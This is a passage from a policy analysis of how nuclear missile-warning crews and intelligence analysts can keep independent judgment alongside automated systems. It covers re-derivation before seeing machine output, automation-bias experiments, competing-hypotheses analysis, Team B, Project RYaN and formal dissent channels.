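The reporting line determines whether a dissenting answer reaches anyone. The cell should record its judgment before it hears the crew's and give it directly to the conference, and the crew's commander should not write the cell members' evaluations. This arrangement requires another senior officer and leaves the president with two official answers that may conflict, which some would call a loss of clear command. The single manager of warning resources whom Hart and Goldwater wanted could still fund both teams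 without editing either answer.

Separate reporting lines cannot stop outside events from influencing both teams. Everyone on duty will be readier to believe an alarm after reading news and intelligence reports that war is near. Planners could keep those reports from the cell, but then its analysts might not know that the adversary had announced an exercise. As a compromise, the analysts could judge the sensor data and record their conclusion before reading the intelligence.

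A commander could test how independent the two teams are by giving both the same difficult recorded and simulated cases, on equipment isolated from the live system. Suppose each team gets 10% of 500 such cases wrong. Independent teams would both be wrong on about five of them. If they are both wrong on 25, half of each team's errors are shared, and studying those cases may reveal the cause.

Such a test can expose heavy dependence, but it cannot prove that two teams would never fail together. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

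## Does it help to make people reach the judgment themselves?

Analysts with their own data and software can still read the computer's answer first and then look for reasons to agree with it. Re-derivation reverses that order by requiring analysts to record their own judgment before they see the computer's. Psychologists use much the same sequence in the laboratory. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a widely used framework in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice from an AI and then makes a final decision. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) explains another benefit of recording the first answer. If the person and the AI agree at the end, only that earlier record can show whether the person reached the answer alone.

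### Re-derivation at a console

There seems to be no public description of such a procedure for missile warning, but accounts of the warning system are detailed enough to sketch one.

Analysts cannot read all the raw data, so a workable display would show the position, brightness and duration of each heat source detected by satellite, each radar's own tracks, the condition of the sensors and communication lines, and a list of tests and exercises under way. Software computes most of this too, but before it assesses whether there is an attack. The display would hide the merged track, the software's label for the object, its confidence score and the opinions of other posts. If the alarm gets louder as the score rises, the display would also have to hide the difference in volume.

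The analyst then enters no, medium or high confidence in an attack and briefly notes the evidence that decided it. These are the same levels that warning teams report on Blair's schedule. The system timestamps and locks the entry, then shows the machine's answer. The analyst may still change their mind, but both the original and revised entries go to the conference.

Commanders have to decide in advance what happens when the analyst and the machine give different answers. The Soviet rule that Petrov described put the computer first, so the image operators' judgment could hardly matter. The opposite rule would let one tired analyst cancel a correct warning. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, suggest that a third party should examine any discrepancy. A crew would have no time for that before its first report, so it could only pass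 on both answers.

Analysts who look at the data only after an alarm already know the machine has flagged something, and they never examine what it has missed. They could also judge ordinary live data at random times, without knowing whether the machine had flagged anything. Possible threats came up about twice a week in 1979–80, so with ten extra readings a week, only one reading in six overall would follow an alert. The extra readings should not include simulated attacks, which belong on separate equipment, as NORAD learned in 1979.

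### Weaker forms

Organizations often choose something that takes less effort.

| Form | When the person sees the machine's answer | What the person records |
|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | After committing to a judgment | First judgment and any revision |
| Delay | After a fixed wait | Final judgment only |
| Written reason | At once | Final judgment and a reason for it |
| Review after the fact | At once | Approval or a correction |

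Review after the fact is common in government. Agudo and colleagues modeled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its estimate before confirming or changing it, and they disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. The 3.2% covers all ratings, many of which may have been right, but it is hard to believe that officials who formed their own view would disagree so rarely.

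*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that earlier research found less over-reliance on AI advice when users had to give reasons for accepting or rejecting it, but the paper gives no figures. Thomas Dratsch, a radiologist who has studied automation bias, similarly told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to this bias. However, someone who has already seen the answer can usually find a reason for it. A delay gives people a chance to think first, although they may just wait for it to end.

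### What changes when people judge first

Agudo and colleagues tested whether it matters if people give their judgment before or after seeing an AI's. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw an AI's rating before giving their own, and half gave their own first. The AI was fictitious, and its ratings were right for the first two cases but wrong for the last, where its rating contradicted the witness statements. The table shows how many people rated the last case correctly.

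| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Giving their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's wrong rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

People who judged first did much better until they saw the wrong answer. After that, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 gave the correct rating, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium." That rating might be a harmless way to express doubt in court, but medium confidence at a warning center is enough to bring the president into the conference.

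The second experiment used 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating put the guilt of apparently innocent defendants at 18, compared with 28 for people who saw the rating first. For apparently guilty defendants, the ratings were 80 and 71. But once both groups had seen the wrong ratings, only about 30% of each got all three cases right. Most of the benefit was therefore in the first judgment, and a center that had its crews re-derive an assessment but kept only their final answers would lose most of that benefit.

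*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to make people think: judging before seeing the AI's advice, waiting 30 seconds for the advice, and seeing it only on request. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The results below are for identifying the ingredient and combine all three designs.

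| | No AI | AI answer shown at once | Designs meant to force thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than waiting 30 seconds. The protection was also limited, since people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions and were right less often than if they had accepted every answer the AI gave. Participants tended to give lower ratings to the designs under which they relied least on wrong advice, which suggests that crews might try to get around such a procedure.

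Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence, in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which clinicians' diagnostic scores averaged 75% without AI, 82% with AI as a second opinion and 85% with AI as a first opinion. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but clinicians who saw the AI first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

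The clinical trial contradicts Agudo and colleagues less than it seems to. Its AI scored 87% on its own, so people who saw the AI's answer early usually saw a good one. The main result from Agudo and colleagues concerns cases where the machine is wrong. Judging first helps protect against those errors, but it can make people less accurate when the machine is right. In their first experiment, the AI was right in two cases, and 63% of the people who saw its answer first judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. The larger second experiment found no significant difference.

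### Does expertise protect people?

Most of these participants were amateurs with little at stake. Warning crews are trained, and some of the evidence on trained people is alarming. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied how radiologists responded to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

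| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not have to commit to a judgment before seeing the suggestion, so the study shows the problem that re-derivation is supposed to solve but does not test whether re-derivation solves it. A smaller study had better results for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans in which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it, while the most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way.

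When an AI fails to flag something, it can mislead people just as badly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but when the AI had wrongly marked the scan as clear, they detected only 39% and spent less time looking at the cancers. In a warning center, the random readings of live data would help guard against this kind of error.

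An expert who changes their mind after seeing the machine's answer may be right to do so. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents said they revised their first readings because they had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A warning analyst could record which of these happened, since a conference learns much more from hearing that the analyst missed a second plume than from hearing that the system is usually right.

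In the experiments closest to military warning, people have a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified the aircraft and then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. Participants changed 23% of their answers, but not every change was an error, because the advice was sometimes right. When the advice was said to come from an AI, people with a little knowledge of AI switched most often, at about 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most.

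Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. Looking only at trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

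The researchers credit military education and familiarity with AI, though they did not test whether either was the cause. The public had taken part three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Everyone in both groups made their own judgment first, so the experiment cannot show whether judging first helped.

The cadets also appeared to reject correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public, but this figure is probably too high. The paper says the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials account for nearly all the easy AI trials the design would produce. Some of the "rejections" were therefore probably cases where the cadet already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. If the true rate were as high as reported, it would be a serious drawback of judging first, because people who have committed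 to an answer may refuse a valid correction.

All these experiments may understate how much a warning crew would trust its software. The simulated systems were wrong in about a quarter to a half of cases, and participants had only minutes to get used to them, whereas a crew might work for years without seeing its software make a serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy stayed very high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

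### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have long tried to make people judge separately. Before a patient gets a high-risk drug, such as an opioid, one nurse prepares the dose and another checks it. The second nurse is supposed to work out the dose from the original order, without cues from the first, before comparing it with the prepared medicine.

People who are required to double-check a judgment seldom reach it independently. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and others in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse had already influenced the second, for example by telling them the dose, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. A hospital that counted only completed checks would have missed this problem.

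It is uncertain whether independent checks would do better, because researchers have observed so few of them. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites another systematic review, which found too little evidence to say that double checking produces fewer errors than single checking. Most of the studies in that review had not established whether the checks were independent. In the intensive care study itself, double checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. Staff tend to cut the check short even when they know they are in an exercise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check, and just under half checked the dosage.

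Independent judgment is easier to protect in a warning center than on a hospital ward, because software can withhold the machine's answer until the analyst has entered one, while nurses can hardly avoid hearing a colleague read out a dose. Crews could still get around this by entering "medium" at once or by asking a colleague at the next console what the machine had answered. Supervisors would therefore have to check how long analysts took, how often they gave the same vague first answer, and how often their first answers differed from the machine's. If the answers almost never differed over hundreds of hard cases, that would suggest the analysts had stopped judging for themselves.

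### When the machine is better than the person

The strongest objection to re-derivation is that it may replace good answers with bad ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved the result where people were better than the AI and made it worse where the AI was better.

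Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up their 2024 analysis with *AutoAnalysis*, which covers experiments on generative AI from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The update also left out simple classifiers and rule-based aids. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, may therefore be the better guide to missile-warning software.

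A short calculation shows how hard it is to improve on a good machine. Suppose the machine is wrong in a fraction e of cases. A person who reviews its answers corrects a fraction f of its errors but spoils a fraction s of its correct answers. The review improves accuracy only if

ef > (1 − e)s

If the person catches 60% of the machine's errors, the review stops being worthwhile, in terms of accuracy alone, at the following points.

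| Machine's accuracy | Share of correct answers the person can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 75% | 20% |
| 90% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.06% |

If a machine is right 99% of the time, a person who wrongly overrules one in 100 of its correct answers adds more errors than they remove, even if they catch most of its mistakes.

Re-derivation can avoid part of this loss if the conference receives the machine's unaltered answer along with the analyst's first judgment. Someone must then combine the two, though, and could make the same mistakes as the participants in the experiments. Dividing the work can also limit the loss. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they describe this finding as exploratory. A crew could leave the trajectories to the software and spend its time on questions that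 need judgment, such as whether a test is running.

### Judging an attack that has never happened

The objection assumes that someone knows the machine is more accurate. Engineers can check this for missile tracking by comparing predicted points of impact with real ones, but they can't check it for the judgment that a nuclear attack is under way. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack. A program that always output "no attack" would have been right every time. The only substitute for real attacks is simulated ones, and the people who design the simulations decide what an attack looks like.

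Measuring accuracy also counts all errors equally, although their consequences here differ. A false report of high confidence that an attack is under way could start a nuclear war, whereas if officers wrongly dismissed a real attack, submarines could still retaliate. A procedure that makes the combined judgment slightly less accurate overall can therefore be reasonable if it makes a false "high" much less likely.

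Commanders could write that preference into the rule for disagreements. An analyst whose first judgment was "no" could hold back a declaration of high confidence. An analyst who saw an attack that the machine did not could alert the second cell but could not raise the confidence level alone. Under this rule, however, one mistaken analyst could delay the warning of a real attack, perhaps until a prompt launch was no longer possible.

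Trainers could at least use simulators to settle whether the order of judgment matters for real crews. They could randomly assign crew members to see the software's answer before or after judging, include some false attacks and some real ones that the software missed, and compare the two groups' first and final answers. Roughly 50 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between 66% and 37% in the first Spanish experiment. Trainers would find it harder to reproduce the trust that builds up over years of correct answers. If the software erred in only one case in 100, a crew that worked through 20 cases in each drill would see an error about once in five drills.

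## Does mandated alternative analysis improve judgments?

A warning crew that must make its first report within three minutes has no time for a long formal method, but analysts working on strategic warning usually do. US law requires their agencies to consider other explanations of the same evidence where appropriate, and two decades of experience show what this requirement can achieve.

### What the law and the directive require

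The requirement followed two intelligence failures. The National Intelligence University traces it to the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Three provisions of the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* deal with how analysts reach judgments:

- Section 1017 tells the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". The Act treats this as another name for red-team analysis.
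- Section 1019 requires a person or office to review finished reports. The reviewers may not help write any report. They check whether analysts described their sources properly, expressed their uncertainty, separated evidence from assumptions and included alternatives. They must also survey analysts each year about objectivity.
- Section 1020 requires someone in the director's office to hear its analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure.

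None of these sections names a technique. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, write that the Act mandated structured analytic techniques, but the Act's text leaves agencies free to decide how and when to consider alternatives.

The Act led to the formal standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (Belfer Center, 2024). The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources, and to meet nine tradecraft standards. One of the nine is that reports should assess plausible alternative hypotheses, particularly when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious effects. Both conditions apply to a possible nuclear attack.

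The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which nuclear warning procedures appear to combine. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and the directive gives each likelihood term a range, so "likely" means 55–80%. Confidence is how good the basis for the judgment is. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Warning teams on Blair's schedule, however, report only a level of confidence. "Medium confidence" could mean even odds based on good data or a strong suspicion based on poor data, and a president might respond differently to each.

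### Is the dispersal an exercise?

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes the most common techniques. In structured brainstorming, a group generates ideas before anyone settles on an explanation. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they have taken for granted and ask what would follow if it were wrong. Indicators are events that analysts list in advance and then watch for. Other techniques assign people to challenge the main view, such as a devil's advocate who argues against it or a Team B that develops a rival one.

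The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. Row by row, she rates how well the evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She drops evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then adds up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. She then checks whether the result depends on a few doubtful ratings and lists future events that would change it.

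Suppose satellites show an adversary's mobile missile launchers leaving their garrisons. The launchers may be on an exercise, hiding from an attack the adversary's leaders fear, or preparing to attack. The departure fits all three explanations, so the analyst excludes it from the evidence she uses to compare them. The table shows how she rates four other pieces of evidence against each explanation and, in brackets, the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation were true. All the figures are invented.

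| Evidence | Exercise | Hiding from attack | Preparing to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same units dispersed this month in earlier years | 2 (80%) | −1 (10%) | −1 (10%) |
| The adversary has not announced an exercise | −1 (20%) | 2 (90%) | 2 (90%) |
| Warheads have left storage | −1 (10%) | 1 (60%) | 2 (90%) |
| Leaders are appearing in public as usual | 2 (90%) | 0 (50%) | −1 (20%) |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−2** |

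The method ranks hiding first and puts an exercise level with preparation for an attack, but it leaves out how common each event is. Suppose that in calm periods 90% of dispersals are exercises, 9% are attempts to hide and 1% are preparations for an attack. To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst should multiply each base rate by the four chances in its column. This gives about 0.0130 for an exercise (0.90 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9), 0.0024 for hiding and 0.00016 for an attack. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, dividing each figure by the total of all three gives the probability of that explanation.

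| | Exercise | Hiding from attack | Preparing to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in a calm period | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Probability in a crisis (base rates of 40%, 50% and 10%) | 28% | 65% | 8% |

In the calm period, two explanations that tie in the matrix have probabilities of 83% and 1%. A single score can also change the ranking. If a second analyst scored the warhead movement −2 under "exercise" but agreed with the first about everything else, an exercise would fall to last place, below an attack. Mandel and colleagues show with a similar example that three analysts who largely agree can reach three different rankings.

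The matrix can still help an analyst see that an adversary might attack in the month of its usual exercise, using the exercise as cover. If the chance of seeing the familiar timing before an attack were 80% instead of 10%, the probability of an attack in the calm period would rise from 1% to about 8%. An analyst who looked only for evidence of an exercise might miss this possibility.

### Testing the matrix on working analysts

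The most direct test involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half attended a half-day training session on analysis of competing hypotheses and were told to use it, while the other half worked however they liked. All of them judged how likely it was that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' theorem, he had a 46% chance of belonging to one tribe and smaller chances of belonging to the others.

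Two papers report the results. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities the analysts gave, and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the analysts' written work. Both papers cover the same 50 people, so they count as one experiment.

| | Competing hypotheses | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
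| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The method did not make analysts more accurate. Those who used it made slightly larger errors, though this could have been due to chance. The difference in how analysts used population shares was statistically significant, and the method gives no guidance on these base rates. Analysts who used the method were much better at recognizing which facts were informative, but this was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their final probabilities.

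Few of the 25 analysts followed the method fully. Only five counted just the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires. Another 19 also counted the evidence in favor, which avoided one of the method's weaknesses. Only one analyst applied the ratings consistently across the evidence. Dhami and colleagues found that even British Defence Intelligence had changed the method in its manual, which tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. A manager who knew only that analysts had "used competing hypotheses" would therefore not know which procedure they had followed.

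The experiment used one artificial problem with exact figures and no deception. Supporters of the method could say that it helps most when analysts do not know the possible explanations, and this task supplied all four. Mandel and colleagues see no reason for a method that fails on an easy problem to do better on a harder one. Their argument is reasonable for combining evidence, but the experiment could not show whether the method helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss.

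Other evidence is mixed. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. In a 2004 experiment, the competing-hypotheses method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, only among participants who were not professional analysts. A dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a sample of earlier research and found moderate to strong evidence for the method. It also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against the rule of adding up only the negative ratings.

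### What analysts do under the mandate

Artner and colleagues read 63 finished reports from 2013 and 2014 to see how agencies used structured techniques.

| Reports | Total | Used a structured technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues | 20 | 8 |

The National Intelligence Council brings together analysis from across the agencies. Two of its four papers were built around a technique, and the other two used one only in a box or an appendix. Some analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, although most of the CIA papers explained their research methods.

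Reports that used the techniques usually discussed a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. A wider range could help a president prepare for an unexpected dispersal of missiles. But a report can meet the standard by listing three scenarios and still rate the wrong one most likely. The reviewers did not compare the reports with what later happened, and the agencies' own review programs did not measure accuracy either.

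Many analysts complained to Artner and colleagues that the techniques took too long, especially for short reports with tight deadlines. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports a survey of 80 analysts, one in three of whom never used the techniques. The survey found no significant link between use and time pressure, but analysts who had been trained in the techniques or thought them valuable were more likely to use them. Lack of time may therefore be partly an excuse, though a survey of one agency is not enough to establish this.

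### Averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues had more success when they corrected the analysts' probabilities afterward. The average error was 23 percentage points. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities so that they added up to 100% cut it to 15 points, and a simpler adjustment, dividing each probability by the total, cut it to 13. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, though groups of three got most of the benefit of averaging.

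Some of that improvement is little evidence of the analysts' insight. Averaging sets of random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, because averages avoid extreme answers and none of the correct probabilities was extreme. But averaging the analysts' answers also helped put the four tribes in the right order, which averaging random numbers did not, so their answers contained useful information that averaging brought out.

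Averaging works best if analysts judge separately, as they did in the experiment, because a persuasive colleague can otherwise lead them all into the same error. Agencies more often have one analyst write a draft and colleagues review it, so the reviewers see an answer before forming their own.

For the missile dispersal, three analysts might each record a probability for every explanation before meeting. If they put the chance that it is preparation for an attack at 1%, 4% and 25%, the average is 10%. Officials should also see the three figures, because the analyst who said 25% may have noticed something the others missed. Directive 203 already requires agencies to point out significant differences in judgment to readers. Recording the probabilities would take a few minutes, far less time than filling in a matrix.

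### Assigned and sincere opponents

Another way to make a group consider alternatives is to appoint someone to disagree. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared these devil's advocates with people who sincerely held the minority view. In one, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant favored low compensation in a legal case and learned that two others agreed. A fourth person either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Arguments on both sides were prepared in advance, and the sincere and assigned dissenters used the same ones.

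Afterward, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, while those who had faced sincere dissent considered a wider range of ideas. A second experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed, and varied whether they knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent again worked better.

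Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that began with a real disagreement searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate. In Nemeth's first experiment, the arguments were the same across conditions, so the difference probably came from what people believed about the speaker, since an objection is easy to dismiss when everyone knows the speaker is playing a part.

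Devil's advocacy may still be useful. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* counts it among the three techniques with moderate to strong support, and a group with no real dissenter may have no better choice. But a warning organization that wants the benefit of disagreement should first find out who already disagrees by collecting separate judgments before the discussion. It needs to assign a devil's advocate only if everyone agrees.

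### Team B, 1976

One of the CIA papers in the RAND sample used a Team A/Team B exercise, but Artner and colleagues could not tell whether the two teams really disagreed. In the exercise that gave the technique its name, the teams did disagree, but the organizers had chosen the disagreement in advance.

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let teams of outside experts use classified data to write rival assessments of Soviet strategic forces. The president's board of intelligence advisers had pressed for this because it thought the official estimates were too optimistic. Two teams studied the technical questions of missile accuracy and air defense. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes and later known as Team B, studied Soviet intentions. In its report, the team acknowledged that its members were known for taking a more somber view of the Soviet threat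 than the intelligence agencies did.

There were good reasons to challenge the official view. Earlier estimates had understated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build in the 1960s. Team B also accused analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, a recognized error in intelligence work. But it replaced their assumptions with its own. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number it actually had. When Team B found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, it suggested that such a system might already exist undetected, reasoning that would make the hypothesis impossible to disprove.

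A Senate committee later criticized the team for representing only part of the range of opinion. The team was independent of the CIA, but its members were not very independent of each other, and anyone who saw the list of names could have predicted much of its conclusion. A parallel cell for nuclear warning could have the same flaw even with its own data and software. If commanders picked analysts known to doubt every alarm, or to fear the worst, the cell's answer would reflect the choice of analysts more than the evidence about the missiles. Choosing qualified analysts by lot would avoid this, as would including people who had disagreed in earlier cases.

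### Project RYaN

The Soviet Union had the opposite problem in the 1980s, when officers who disagreed with their superiors' hypothesis supplied evidence for it anyway. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a worldwide watch for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike, called RYaN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad received lists of indicators, such as lights burning late in defense ministries, unusual movements by officials and blood drives.

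The KGB also had a computer model that combined thousands of military, economic and political measures and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. According to a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisers, the KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60% or more, but the figure had fallen to 45% by 1984. The advisers thought the model might have increased Soviet fears of an attack.

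Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said he and his colleagues did not believe the West was about to attack. They reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow treated the reports as evidence and asked for more. Gordievsky also supplied copies of KGB instructions, which support his account of what Moscow wanted. The evidence for what his colleagues privately thought is weaker. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

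Analysis of competing hypotheses might have helped here, because its one clear benefit in the British experiment was in recognizing informative evidence. A light on late in a ministry is as consistent with a budget deadline as with a war plan, so it should count for little. But a matrix filled in at Moscow headquarters could not have restored doubts that officers had left out of their reports. A better reporting form would have required each officer to state, next to every indicator, how likely they thought an attack was. Headquarters would then have seen that officers who reported signs of an attack did not believe one was coming.

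The same problem could affect an AI system that assesses strategic warning. If it learns from reports that officers have shaped to please their superiors, it will treat the officers' caution or ambition as information about the adversary. Its output will also look more objective than the reports, and its readers will be further from anyone who could explain those reports.

### The mandate after the cuts at ODNI

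In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced a plan to cut her office's staff by more than 40%. The plan included closing the group that wrote long-range forecasts and moving the National Intelligence University into the National Defense University.

The Act, as amended through December 18, 2025, still contains all three provisions on alternative analysis and analytic integrity. Congress amended a separate requirement for annual training in the analytic standards that same month, and that requirement remains in the notes to the U.S. Code.

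But the Act does not set a minimum number of reviewers or specify how many reports they must examine. It requires only "an individual or entity" for each of the first two tasks and an individual for the third, so a director could comply with very few people. Directive 203 goes further by requiring a senior official, the analytic ombuds, to hear complaints in confidence and hold no other post in the office. But a director can amend the directive without Congress, and analysts may hesitate to go to the ombuds after senior intelligence officials were dismissed in 2025.

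Drafting tools could make it easier to comply with the standards. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the US agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarizes public and commercially available information and answers follow-up questions. A language model could also fill in a matrix of hypotheses or write the section on alternatives in seconds, which would address the complaint that these techniques take too long.

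If a model wrote the paragraph on alternatives, the paragraph would no longer show that an analyst had considered one. If the same model also drafted the main judgment, both could contain the same mistake. The model would also be arguing the other side only because someone had told it to, like the devil's advocates in the experiments, although those experiments tested people's reactions to other people. Analysts could use the model more safely by first recording their own probabilities and then asking it for explanations they had left out. In the missile example, it might suggest that the adversary had timed an attack to coincide with its annual exercise, and the analysts could then look for evidence of this themselves.

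## Do formal dissent channels change decisions?

The KGB officers in London who doubted that an attack was coming had no safe way to tell Moscow. The US State Department created its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, partly to bring such doubts to senior officials and partly to keep them out of the newspapers. Berndt, a department historian, and Holzer, who once oversaw the channel, date the right to dissent to February 1971 and the formal channel to April 1972 in *The State Department Dissent Channel*.

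### From an embassy to the secretary of state

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its internal manual, sets out the procedure. Some details may have changed since, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) gives the same deadlines.

The writer must be a US citizen employed directly by the department or one of its sister agencies. Contractors, retirees and locally hired foreign embassy staff may not use the channel. The message must concern a substantive question of foreign policy on which the writer cannot get a full and timely hearing through ordinary channels. The writer needs no one's approval to send it. An ambassador who receives a message must forward it promptly, and doing so does not imply agreement.

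The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state. The office may reject a message that does not meet the criteria. Otherwise it must immediately give copies to the secretary, the deputy secretary and three other officials. Its director has two working days to acknowledge the message and normally 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply.

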